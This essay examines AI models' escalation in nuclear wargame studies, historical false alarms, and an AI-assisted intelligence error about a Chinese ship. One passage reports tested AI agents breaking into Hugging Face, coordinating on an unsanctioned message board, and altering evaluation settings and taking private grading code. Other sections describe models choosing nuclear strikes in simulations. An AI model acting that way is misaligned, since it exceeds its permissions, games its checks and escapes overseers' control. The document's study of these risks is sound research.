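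"Restraint" is too favorable a description of a state that had moved nuclear weapons forward two turns earlier. Grabo trusted military preparations more than political gestures and would probably have taken that deployment seriously. But the deployment's value, 175, was also the median of GPT-5.2's highest moves in games without a deadline, where it rarely went further. The same preparation was usually a false alarm in those games, but in this one it came three turns before the deadline and shortly before a strike. Gemini had enough information to tell the two situations apart.

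In two other games, the losing model came even closer to a correct warning. In the first-strike scenario, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of crying wolf might hide a real strategic strike, but forecast nothing worse than a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which another accident turned into all-out war. In the other game, a 12-turn standoff, Claude was almost four points ahead on turn 11 when it wrote that "desperation may override those constraints" and predicted a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won the game.

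Forecasts fell at least 200 points short of the rival's actual move in only 6% of cases for Claude, 8% for Gemini and 11% for GPT-5.2. An evaluator who looked only at average accuracy would have thought all three were fairly good forecasters. Models' early forecasts of a real war were also optimistic. In a test by Li and colleagues on the 2026 war in the Middle East, models first predicted rapid containment, then a longer war as news came in.

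Better forecasts might not have produced better outcomes. In another first-strike game, Gemini noticed that GPT-5.2 had announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row while its nuclear use increased. Gemini treated this as a warning sign, concluded that the announcements were cover for a real attack, and launched all-out nuclear war on turn 4. This was the only deliberate choice of all-out war in the tournament.

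### Accidents and the 95% figure

Payne's simulation included an accident rule. Whenever a side made a nuclear-level move, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of raising it by one to three rungs on the escalation ladder, and only that side knew the change was a mistake. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars came from this rule. The model had chosen lower rungs, 725 in one game and 950 in the other, although some of the paper's footnotes list the wars as its own choices.

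Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns. No model told its rival that a move had been unintended, and the rivals took accidents for deliberate aggression. Nobody could have predicted a particular accident from earlier turns, but the overall risk could be calculated. With a 10% chance of an accident each turn, a side that makes nuclear-level moves for ten turns has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of at least one. Time spent near the top of the escalation ladder was therefore a warning sign, whatever either side intended.

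The best-known figure from the experiment is 95%, which commentators usually give as the share of games with tactical nuclear use. In the paper's overview of results, however, 95% is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, and Payne adds that actual use was less common. A later passage on the nuclear taboo gives 95% as the share with tactical use. Payne's short article for King's College, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), also reports tactical use in almost all games.

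The results for each model confirm the 95% figure for mutual signalling. Across the 21 games, 41 of the 42 sides signalled, so both sides did so in 20 games. The results can't confirm the 95% figure for nuclear use. In total, 32 of the 42 sides, or 76%, used a nuclear weapon at some point, apparently including cases in which an accident escalated their action to that level. GPT-5.2's game against itself never went beyond signalling, so the 95% figure can be right only if at least one side used a nuclear weapon in every other game. That is possible, but it is safer to say that about three sides in four used one, which is still alarming.

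### Games that stayed calm

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected the same result but did not see it at first. They had AI players lead two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, through a crisis over a disputed border. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely rather than choosing from a menu. They avoided war but carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the game went nuclear.

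League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so their results cast doubt on the earlier ones but do not refute them. They also changed both the goals and the format of the moves from those Payne used, and say they do not know which change mattered. Their result still suggests a very early sign, because anyone who could read Red's instructions would have seen the difference before the first turn.

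Payne's rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the higher rung generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' rungs, and territory decided the game. Payne finds it puzzling that no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, but these rules may help explain it. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return to the starting line.

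Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, showed that users can reduce escalation without technical skill. They repeated the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they chose because they expected it to be hard to restrain. Lowering the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is, from 1 to nearly 0 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Adding a short instruction to the prompt, telling the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting, cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation instead cut it by only 8%.

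The day-by-day scores are less reassuring. On the last day, the untreated games averaged 11.1 points, against 6.7 at low temperature and 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction. With the instruction, the final day's score was more than twice the average for the game, which suggests that the instruction slowed escalation but did not prevent it. A slower rise is still valuable for warning. So is a more regular one, because a jump is easier to notice when runs otherwise look alike. Low temperature narrowed the range of scores from about 1–12 to about 1–5. However, Elbaum and Panter tested only one small model, with ten runs per treatment. A government can also apply such measures only to its own systems.

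### One decision at a time

In two studies from August 2026, models made a single decision instead of playing a long game. The results show how reliably one answer from a model predicts what it will recommend next time, but they don't directly show on which turn escalation occurs.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. About half of the scenarios were about escalation. They varied which country the model was advising and how the question described the threat, and asked every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of those answers were threats, and every model chose to use the weapons less than 2% of the time.

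The models often gave different answers to the same question. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once and got a moderate answer could easily have got a nuclear threat by asking again. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

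The country a model advised affected its answers more than the wording of the prompt did. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that this may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. Extra sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear choices by at most 8 percentage points, and by only 4 for GPT-5.2. This makes it a little less likely that frightening language alone explains GPT-5.2's behavior in Payne's deadline games, though a sentence in a questionnaire exerts much less pressure than a whole scenario.

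Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, scripted the first nine rounds of a crisis and asked nine models to choose the tenth and last move. The rival had no nuclear weapons, so a nuclear strike guaranteed victory without retaliation. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs with an English prompt and 17% with a Japanese one. The language of the reasoning seemed to matter most. In a version where Claude's side was already winning, it launched in 93% of runs when an English prompt told it to reason in English, and in 37% when the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language.

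GPT-5.2 took part in Payne's tournament and in both of these tests, which allows a direct comparison:

| Test | What the rules rewarded | GPT-5.2's use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Nothing; the model recommends one of five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | The higher rung gains territory | 1 of 6 sides |
| Payne, deadline | The same, but time runs out | 8 of 8 sides |
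| Touchent | Launching wins at once, without retaliation | 93–100% of runs |

GPT-5.2 appears peaceful or aggressive depending on the rules. The tests differ in too many ways to prove that the reward is the cause, but the table fits League and Dawson's suspicion better than it fits the idea that GPT-5.2 has a fixed level of aggression. A low score on one test is therefore poor evidence of how a model will behave under different instructions.

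### What these games are evidence of

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between models are not really wargames. They see a wargame as a way of studying human judgment under pressure, and its most valuable product as the discussion in which players explain why they acted as they did. Games between models provide data on models, and since people would still be in charge of a nuclear crisis today, they argue that little can be learned from such games about how one would unfold. Some experimenters accept this point from the outset. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, a 2026 paper on crisis bargaining, says its primary aim is not to show that models behave as states or leaders do.

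Panda and Reddie are not surprised that models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about backing down. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on public text therefore learns the exaggerated version. Rivera and colleagues suggested something similar in 2024. This account is plausible, but it doesn't explain why League and Dawson's players were calm until one of them received an objective, since the training text was presumably the same throughout.

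League and Dawson agree that these games reveal more about models than about human war, but argue that this is a good reason to study them. They expect teams of people and AI systems to make future decisions, so the models' tendencies would become part of how a state behaves. Elbaum and Panter report that American national security users have already begun working with such models. Payne does not expect anyone to give models the nuclear codes, and is more concerned about the advice they give to human strategists.

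The reply is convincing about advice. If an adviser's recommendations change sharply as a deadline approaches, the person receiving them needs to know, and a game can reveal the change. But the objection still holds for the time available in a crisis. A turn in Payne's game has no fixed length, nobody has to wake a minister or recall a ship, and the experimenter decides how soon each side learns what the other has done. We therefore can't infer from a strike on turn 19 how many hours a real government would have.

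Running one model a thousand times measures that model very precisely, as League and Dawson point out, but any bias it has will be in all thousand runs. There is also no nuclear war to check the results against. Historical cases are of limited help because models may reproduce their training data. In Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of the state of the simulated world. And if models judge war differently when tested for alignment, according to the title of a September 2026 paper, low escalation in a simulation may be partly an effect of the test.

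League and Dawson propose to begin with a small experiment, using one fixed version of a model, one scenario and a few hundred runs, and varying only whether the players choose from a menu and whether they have an assigned goal. Governments would then know what to inspect first. If assigned goals cause the escalation, they would start with the instructions, and if training causes it, with the model.

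### Which signs gave notice

The deadline was the most useful warning sign in these experiments because an observer could know about it before the first move. For GPT-5.2, it almost perfectly separated games with high escalation from games with low escalation. It was useless for Claude, which typically peaked at threatening cities whether or not there was a deadline. An observer could learn whether a deadline affected a model only by testing the model with and without one, and a government will seldom be able to test its adversary's model. It is therefore sensible to treat an approaching deadline as dangerous with any model, particularly when the other side is losing.

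Gaps between what a side said and what it did were a weaker warning, because they showed that its words were unreliable but not what it would do instead. Once Claude had done much more than it announced, its rivals had reason to treat its later announcements as a minimum. When GPT-5.2's actions differed from its words in the games without a deadline, it usually did less than it had said. It issued 241 of the tournament's 285 conditional threats and often didn't fully carry them out, so its rivals learned to discount what it said.

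The models' written reasoning may have been more informative than their public actions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning in Touchent's English-language test, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs in which its reasoning used moral terms such as "civilians" and in 11 of the 17 in which it did not. Touchent chose the words after reading the answers, and 30 runs are very few, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, staff could look for such language, or for remarks that time has run out, before anyone acts on a recommendation. This would work only for a government's own systems, since no adversary will share its models' reasoning.

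GPT-5.2's record of restraint misled Gemini and Claude, which both relied on it and lost games as a result. The record was accurate, but it came from turns when waiting did GPT-5.2 little harm, so it was almost no help in predicting what GPT-5.2 would do when waiting meant defeat. An analyst predicting what the other side will do on the last night of an ultimatum should therefore give little weight to how calmly it behaved in the preceding weeks.

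## Real false alarms and when they were caught

Real false alarms are better evidence than simulations of how much time people get and what they do with it, because events set the time limit, whereas in a simulation the experimenter decides how long a turn lasts. The best-known cases come from nuclear warning systems between 1979 and 1995, before language models existed. The clearest case involving AI is much more recent and less well documented.

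### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen revealed the error on September 18. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes how it arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

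Commanders believed the report and began preparing to intercept the ship. Military aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board. Officials examined the report more closely "only just before the planned operation", according to CNN's story, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that they stopped the operation before anything happened on the water and that the ship continued its voyage.

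At that point the US could still reverse nearly everything it had done, by turning aircraft around and standing down the boarding party. If armed Americans had boarded the Chinese ship, the outcome would have depended partly on the crew and on Beijing.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. An officer who saw a chatbot's answer would have had an obvious reason to check it, but this answer arrived in the format of an ordinary report. Checking the claim's source before it reached a commander would have exposed the error, but the check came only after the aircraft had taken off.

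All of this rests on four anonymous sources, and not all of them described every step:

| What CNN reported | Sources |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying and did not say where it was bound, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, and US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, did not immediately respond. The warning margin was positive, but the published accounts give no clock times, so outsiders cannot tell whether it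 was ten minutes or half a day. It is also unclear what prompted the officials to look again.

Retellings have already changed the account of who found the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a Special Operations Command analyst, but in CNN's version the analyst wrote the report and other officials found the error. The difference matters because CNN's version describes an organization catching a mistake that the author missed, rather than a person correcting their own work.

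### How close war was

The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one person's judgment. A war would have required the boarding to go ahead, China to respond with force, and both governments to refuse to back down. The boarding was apparently close to happening, but the later steps are guesswork. The Maritime Executive predicts only a significant diplomatic incident.

In the summer of 1993, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it, and it waited at sea for about three weeks while the governments argued. Saudi officials then inspected the cargo at the port of Dammam, with American advisers present, and found no such chemicals. The United States refused to apologize and the Chinese government was furious, but there was no fighting.

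The *Yinhe* case shows that intelligence services could make this kind of mistake without a chatbot. It also shows the value of a slow response, because three weeks of argument left time for a search that both sides accepted. In 2026 American forces were already at war in the region and were preparing to board before anyone had gone back to the evidence. A boarding by armed troops would also have been riskier than an agreed inspection in port. The precedent makes war look less likely than the anonymous source implied, though it can't rule it out.

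### The official response

The main public response came from Congress. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) describes a letter from three senior Democrats, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, to the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence. The senators asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate the ship episode and a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform had reportedly used outdated geographical data. They also wanted investigators to find out whether other significant AI-enabled targeting failures had gone undisclosed.

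The letter shows that three lawmakers with senior roles in overseeing intelligence and defense thought the reports credible enough to demand an inquiry, but it does not confirm CNN's account. It cites public reports and refers to a "potential" AI hallucination, the usual term for a false statement that a model generates. IANS notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failures.

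The Pentagon may struggle to find such errors itself. CNN's sources said that similar mistakes had happened before and that the military had no common guidelines for catching them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026, a few weeks before the ship episode (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). A full staff could have written the missing guidelines, though it might not have caught one analyst's report.

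### November 1979: a test on the live system

On the morning of November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and other command posts. It came from a test scenario, often described as a training tape, that had got into the live warning computer.

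Officers convened a conference to assess the threat. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, and about ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post for nuclear war also took off, without the president on board. Meanwhile, NORAD staff checked the raw data from the warning satellites and contacted the radar stations directly. Neither the satellites nor the radars showed any missiles. The alert lasted about six minutes, and a missile from a submarine near the coast could have arrived in roughly ten.

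The check worked because the satellites and radars did not depend on the computer that had failed. If the officers had asked another command post for confirmation, they would have heard that its screens showed the same attack. That would have been the false confirmation Grabo warned about, produced by a computer network instead of informants.

The American forces could all return to base, but the Soviet Union had learned of the alert. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter about the danger of such errors in a message published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The Archive also published a memo in which Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them was disturbing.

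Shulman was soon proved right. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American displays show incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers had reason to doubt this alarm because the number of missiles kept changing, whereas the test scenario that caused the 1979 alarm had looked realistic. NORAD afterwards moved its software testing to a separate site, which removed the cause of the 1979 alarm but not other causes of failure.

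### September 1983: five missiles

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile. Within minutes it reported four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the command center south of Moscow, had to tell superiors whether the attack was real. Relations between the two countries were very bad after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

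Petrov reported the alarm as false. In a 1999 interview with David Hoffman of *The Washington Post*, he explained that five missiles made no sense as the start of a nuclear war, and that the satellite system was new and not fully trustworthy. The staff who watched the satellite's images could not see a missile. Ground radar would have been the best independent check, but missiles would not have come into its view until several minutes after he had to decide. The radars later detected no missiles, which confirmed his decision, and investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

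Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that the chances of the alarm being real had seemed about even. He became certain it was false only 23 minutes after it sounded, when nothing had exploded. Of the nuclear cases here, this one gives the most support to human judgment, though the support is strange because Petrov was so unsure when he made the decision.

It is less clear that Petrov's decision prevented a war. His superiors could also have waited for radar data, and Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has doubted that Soviet leaders would have launched on satellite data alone. Most of the detail comes from Petrov's recollections years later. Soviet forces took no known step towards a launch, so there was little to reverse.

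### January 1995: a research rocket

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw a fast, multistage rocket that resembled a missile from an American submarine. One fear was that a single warhead exploding high above Russia might blind its radars before a larger attack.

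The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated, apparently for the first time in an emergency. Yeltsin conferred with military leaders. Within roughly eight minutes of detection, radar tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It came down near Svalbard about 24 minutes after launch. *False Alarm, Nuclear Danger* (Geoffrey Forden, Pavel Podvig and Theodore Postol, 2000) notes that Russia's satellites could offer reassurance because they showed no launches from American missile fields.

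Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but the notice, which would have prevented the alarm, never reached the radar crews. A hotline between governments would have helped only if the person answering knew about the notice.

Analysts disagree about how serious the alarm was. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used the briefcase. The war in Chechnya was going badly at the time, and some suspect he was exaggerating the alarm. No Russian forces are known to have moved towards a launch.

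### The four alarms compared

| Alarm | Time available | What contradicted it | Furthest step before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | About 10 to 30 minutes before missiles would have landed; the alert took 6 | Raw satellite data and direct checks with radar stations | Fighters and the president's command aircraft took off |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Less than half an hour before impact; a few minutes to report | The small number of missiles, then the absence of any radar track | An officer reported the alarm to superiors as false |
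| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | About 10 minutes to decide | The rocket's path and the lack of launches from American missile fields | The president's nuclear briefcase was activated |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | No clock times published; officials found the error just before the operation | The intelligence underlying the report | Aircraft took off and a boarding party got ready |

Of these cases, the ship involved the lowest stakes, and people had the most time to check, because a cargo ship at sea takes longer than half an hour to arrive. Yet the check came very late in the sequence, after forces had begun to move towards a specific foreign target.

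A likely reason is that the nuclear systems had built-in ways to check a warning. Their designers knew that any sensor could fail, so they provided other sensors, and officers had a procedure for comparing them. An intelligence report about a cargo has no such built-in check, so someone has to decide to open the file and verify it. In wartime, when a report is plausible and in a familiar format, an officer may think delay is riskier than error.

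### A break-in that was not a false alarm

AI systems can also cause trouble without a false report. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behavior in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

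OpenAI reports that on July 19, five agents drew on the work of others to run commands on the company's own research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. People did not act on any earlier signs in time to prevent this.

In the ship case, people could test a claim before acting, but the agents had already acted in someone else's system, so even a perfect reading of the evidence could only limit the damage. The July incident was not a crisis between states, and no armed force was waiting to respond. But if a government's agents did the same to a foreign military network, the victim would decide what the intrusion meant.

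### Whether people reliably catch such errors

In each of the four false alarms, people stopped the process in time, but this does not establish that human judgment is a dependable safeguard. There is some serious support for the weaker claim that it sometimes prevents disaster. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 study from the London institute Chatham House, examined 13 occasions since 1962 on which nuclear weapons came close to use, and found that individuals had several times prevented it, often by going against protocol. The study took this as a sign of danger, because safety that depends on someone breaking the rules also depends on who is on duty.

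Four successes are also very few. Suppose that people catch only half of all such errors. They would still catch four in a row 1 time in 16:

*0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%*

That is unlikely but far from impossible, even before considering how the cases reached the history books.

In 1980 Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that the American nuclear warning system had produced 147 false alarms between January 1979 and June 1980 that were serious enough to need an evaluation of whether an attack was under way, and another 3,703 that staff dismissed routinely. None led to a launch. This record is much better evidence than a few famous incidents, but most of the alarms were presumably easy to dismiss, so we can learn little from them about how officers would handle a hard one. The 1979 alarm, which looked like a full attack on several screens at once, is closer to a hard case.

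### What survivorship does to the record

Near misses are, by definition, cases that ended well. An error that nobody catches becomes an accident, an atrocity or a war, and historians classify it as that instead. A collection of near misses will therefore show a 100% success rate, however good or bad people are at catching errors. Judging the odds of catching an error from near misses alone is an example of survivorship bias.

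The bias is strongest for nuclear war. If a false alarm had led to a full nuclear exchange in 1983, there might be no one left to compile the table. Anyone who can study these alarms lives in a world where none of them ended that way, so the absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The frequency of alarms is better evidence, because counting the routine ones doesn't depend on having survived a narrow escape.

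For less destructive errors, the public record can overstate or understate how often staff catch them. Imagine 100 false reports that could each have led to an attack, of which staff catch 60, a success rate of 60%. If 30 of the catches and only 5 of the 40 misses become known, the apparent success rate is 30 ÷ 35, or 86%. If only 5 catches become known because most are too routine to report, while 20 misses become known because they cause public disasters, the apparent rate is 5 ÷ 25, or 20%.

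Nobody can say which of these the ship episode resembles. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, but a newspaper reader cannot tell how many were caught by an analyst before anyone fired and how many were caught afterward.

### Cases where the check failed

Some false alarms were not caught in time. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing. But crew members, under pressure while fighting Iranian gunboats, misread the data and reported that the aircraft was descending towards them as an attacking fighter would. The ship launched its missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

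A recent case shows a different failure, in which a person caught the error but the correction did not reach anyone who could stop a missile strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a *Los Angeles Times* report on the investigation into a strike on an Iranian school in late February 2026, which killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that a note from an intelligence analyst identifying the building as a school had been missed, and that military systems did not communicate with each other. This is apparently the Minab strike cited in the senators' letter. How far AI contributed is unsettled, since the senators blame outdated data in an AI platform, while the investigators reportedly stressed the note and the disconnected systems.

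Corrections from other people have also come too late. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook an American jet for a missile and shot it down.

These failures make it hard to defend the claim that human judgment is reliable. The *Vincennes* crew and the NORAD officers were trained professionals who had a few minutes to decide and access to correct data. NORAD's officers followed a procedure that had them check the raw data. On the *Vincennes*, the ship's own system showed the correct reading, but the decision relied more on the crew's mistaken reports.

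### Alarms in the middle of a crisis

The three nuclear alarms also differed in how ready people were to believe them. In 1995 relations between Moscow and Washington were fairly good, so a surprise attack seemed absurd. In a severe crisis, an attack is more likely to begin with, so an officer would have much less reason to doubt the same alarm.

*The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, describes a false alarm during the Cuban missile crisis. On October 28, 1962, radar operators in New Jersey told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida near Tampa. They had been running a test tape when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. The predicted impact time was 9:02 a.m. NORAD learned that the alarm was false when 9:02 passed and nothing exploded. By then it would have been too late to protect Tampa from a real missile.

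Timing also made the ship report more believable. It reached commanders during a war with Iran, when a shipment of nuclear components through the region would have seemed plausible. Petrov noticed that five missiles were too few for a real attack, but the ship report gave officers no similar clue, because language models trained to produce plausible text tend to produce plausible errors. People will probably be worse at catching these errors by intuition than they were at catching those caused by a faulty chip, so checking the original source is more important.

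The inspectors general could help settle how much worse by counting the AI-assisted reports that proved false over a fixed period and recording how far each one got before somebody stopped it, if anybody did.

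## The delay between a warning and an effective response

The nuclear false alarms of 1979, 1983 and 1995 each ended within half an hour, and people spent only part of that time weighing the evidence. The delay between an event and an effective response has five parts: noticing a sign, judging what it means, deciding what to do, transmitting the order, and waiting for the order to take effect. AI affects some of these parts much more than others, so a system that makes one of them ten times faster may barely shorten the total delay.

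### Where the time goes

Software saves the most time in noticing warning signs. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources and find connections that analysts might miss. No watch team could read all that data as it arrives. But the software also adds work at the next stage, because somebody has to judge every extra alarm.

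AI can make judging a warning faster or slower. Agahi describes Northrop Grumman software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or look for odd sensor readings that suggest broken equipment. A check for odd readings might have been useful in June 1980, when a faulty chip made American screens show missiles that didn't exist. But people also have to judge the AI's output. If a chatbot writes a report in two minutes and an officer needs an hour to trace its sources, the work has shifted from the writer to the reader, who may not have time to do it.

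How quickly leaders decide depends on who is available as well as on how fast they think. A program can draft options in seconds, but a prime minister still has to consult ministers and allies, and a longer list of options takes longer to compare. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* reports that during nuclear exercises and real missile incidents, notifications often failed to reach the president's key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined the call. In such cases, a more reliable phone system might save more time than a better AI model.

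Transmission is already quick where armed forces have prepared for it. According to *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), an American nuclear launch order is about half the length of a tweet. Automation could save a little more time, but it could also spread a mistake faster. Blair, a former missile launch officer, knew of an exercise in which US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

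The last part of the delay, the time a response takes to have an effect, depends mostly on physical limits. AI can do little to make a ship turn around sooner, for example. Software is an exception, since an operator can in principle stop an AI agent within seconds, but only after finding where it is running.

### Launch on warning

The delay matters most under launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. Missiles in silos can't move, so an enemy knows where they are, and a president who waits for the first explosions may lose them. American documents also use "launch under attack", sometimes for the same thing and sometimes for a launch that waits for firmer evidence.

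Blair set out the American sequence for an attack by Russian land-based missiles:

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4–9 | Staff notify the president and call the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
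| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles, and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives the order and proves their identity with a code; the Pentagon sends the order out |
| 20–22 | Missile crews check the order and prepare to launch |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode in the United States |

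On this schedule, the president has at most seven minutes to deliberate. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, puts the figure at two or three minutes at best. A president who waited for the radar teams to confirm the attack at minute 15 would have two minutes left, which is in line with that estimate. The confirmation is valuable because radars and infrared satellites work on different physical principles and are unlikely to produce the same error. But Knight-Boyle (2025) notes in *All the King's Weapons* that a president under such pressure might order a launch before the radar teams had reported.

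A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about ten minutes, just as the president's first briefing ended.

Nobody can recall missiles after launch (Carnegie Endowment, 2019), so the point of no return for a false alarm is about minute 22. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov became certain that the Soviet alarm was false 23 minutes after it sounded. On Blair's schedule, American missiles would already have been leaving their silos by then, although radar data would probably have exposed the error sooner.

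Faster software would be of limited help. If it cut the first assessment from three minutes to almost nothing, the president could have ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven. But the radars would not detect the missiles any earlier, so the three extra minutes would come before the best evidence arrived.

The deadline exists because of the missiles in silos, but the United States does not depend on them alone. Blair estimates that American submarines would start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, by which time the first Russian warheads would have landed. According to a Carter administration critique published by the National Security Archive (2019), a president could decide to retaliate within minutes, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

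In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress requested, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) defend keeping the option of responding promptly to a nuclear attack. They argue that a visible ability to do so makes an attack less likely, and that holding back could sometimes leave the United States worse off. They would instead reduce the pressure to decide quickly through more survivable forces and communications, better-prepared advisers and earlier warning. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wants the nuclear powers to move away from prompt retaliation.

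If enough American forces would survive an attack, as Chambers and colleagues believe, a president has little reason to hurry, and the option to launch promptly serves mainly as a signal to enemies. But a president could still use it in response to a convincing false alarm, which is a serious risk to accept for the sake of a signal.

### Five minutes on the *Gettysburg*

In December 2024, the USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American jet over the Red Sea while the Houthis, a Yemeni movement, were firing drones and anti-ship missiles at American ships. The US Navy's investigation includes clock times, so the delay between warning and response can be measured.

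At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time on December 21, the strike group's military lawyer saw "blue tracks", the marking for friendly aircraft, on a supposed enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The *Gettysburg* fired two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26. The first hit a Super Hornet after its two crew members had ejected, and the second missed another by one or two plane lengths. *Five minutes of chaos* reports that, according to the investigation, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

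The order at about 11:30 came about four minutes too late to prevent the second shot, because the missile had left by 11:26. People noticed the problem almost immediately, and word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread during those minutes, so most of the delay was in judging the situation and deciding what to do. Transmission also failed, as people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

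A faster order would probably not have saved the first jet, since the missile was launched at about the time the first sign appeared. It might have mattered for a third Super Hornet, which the *Gettysburg* had targeted but did not fire on.

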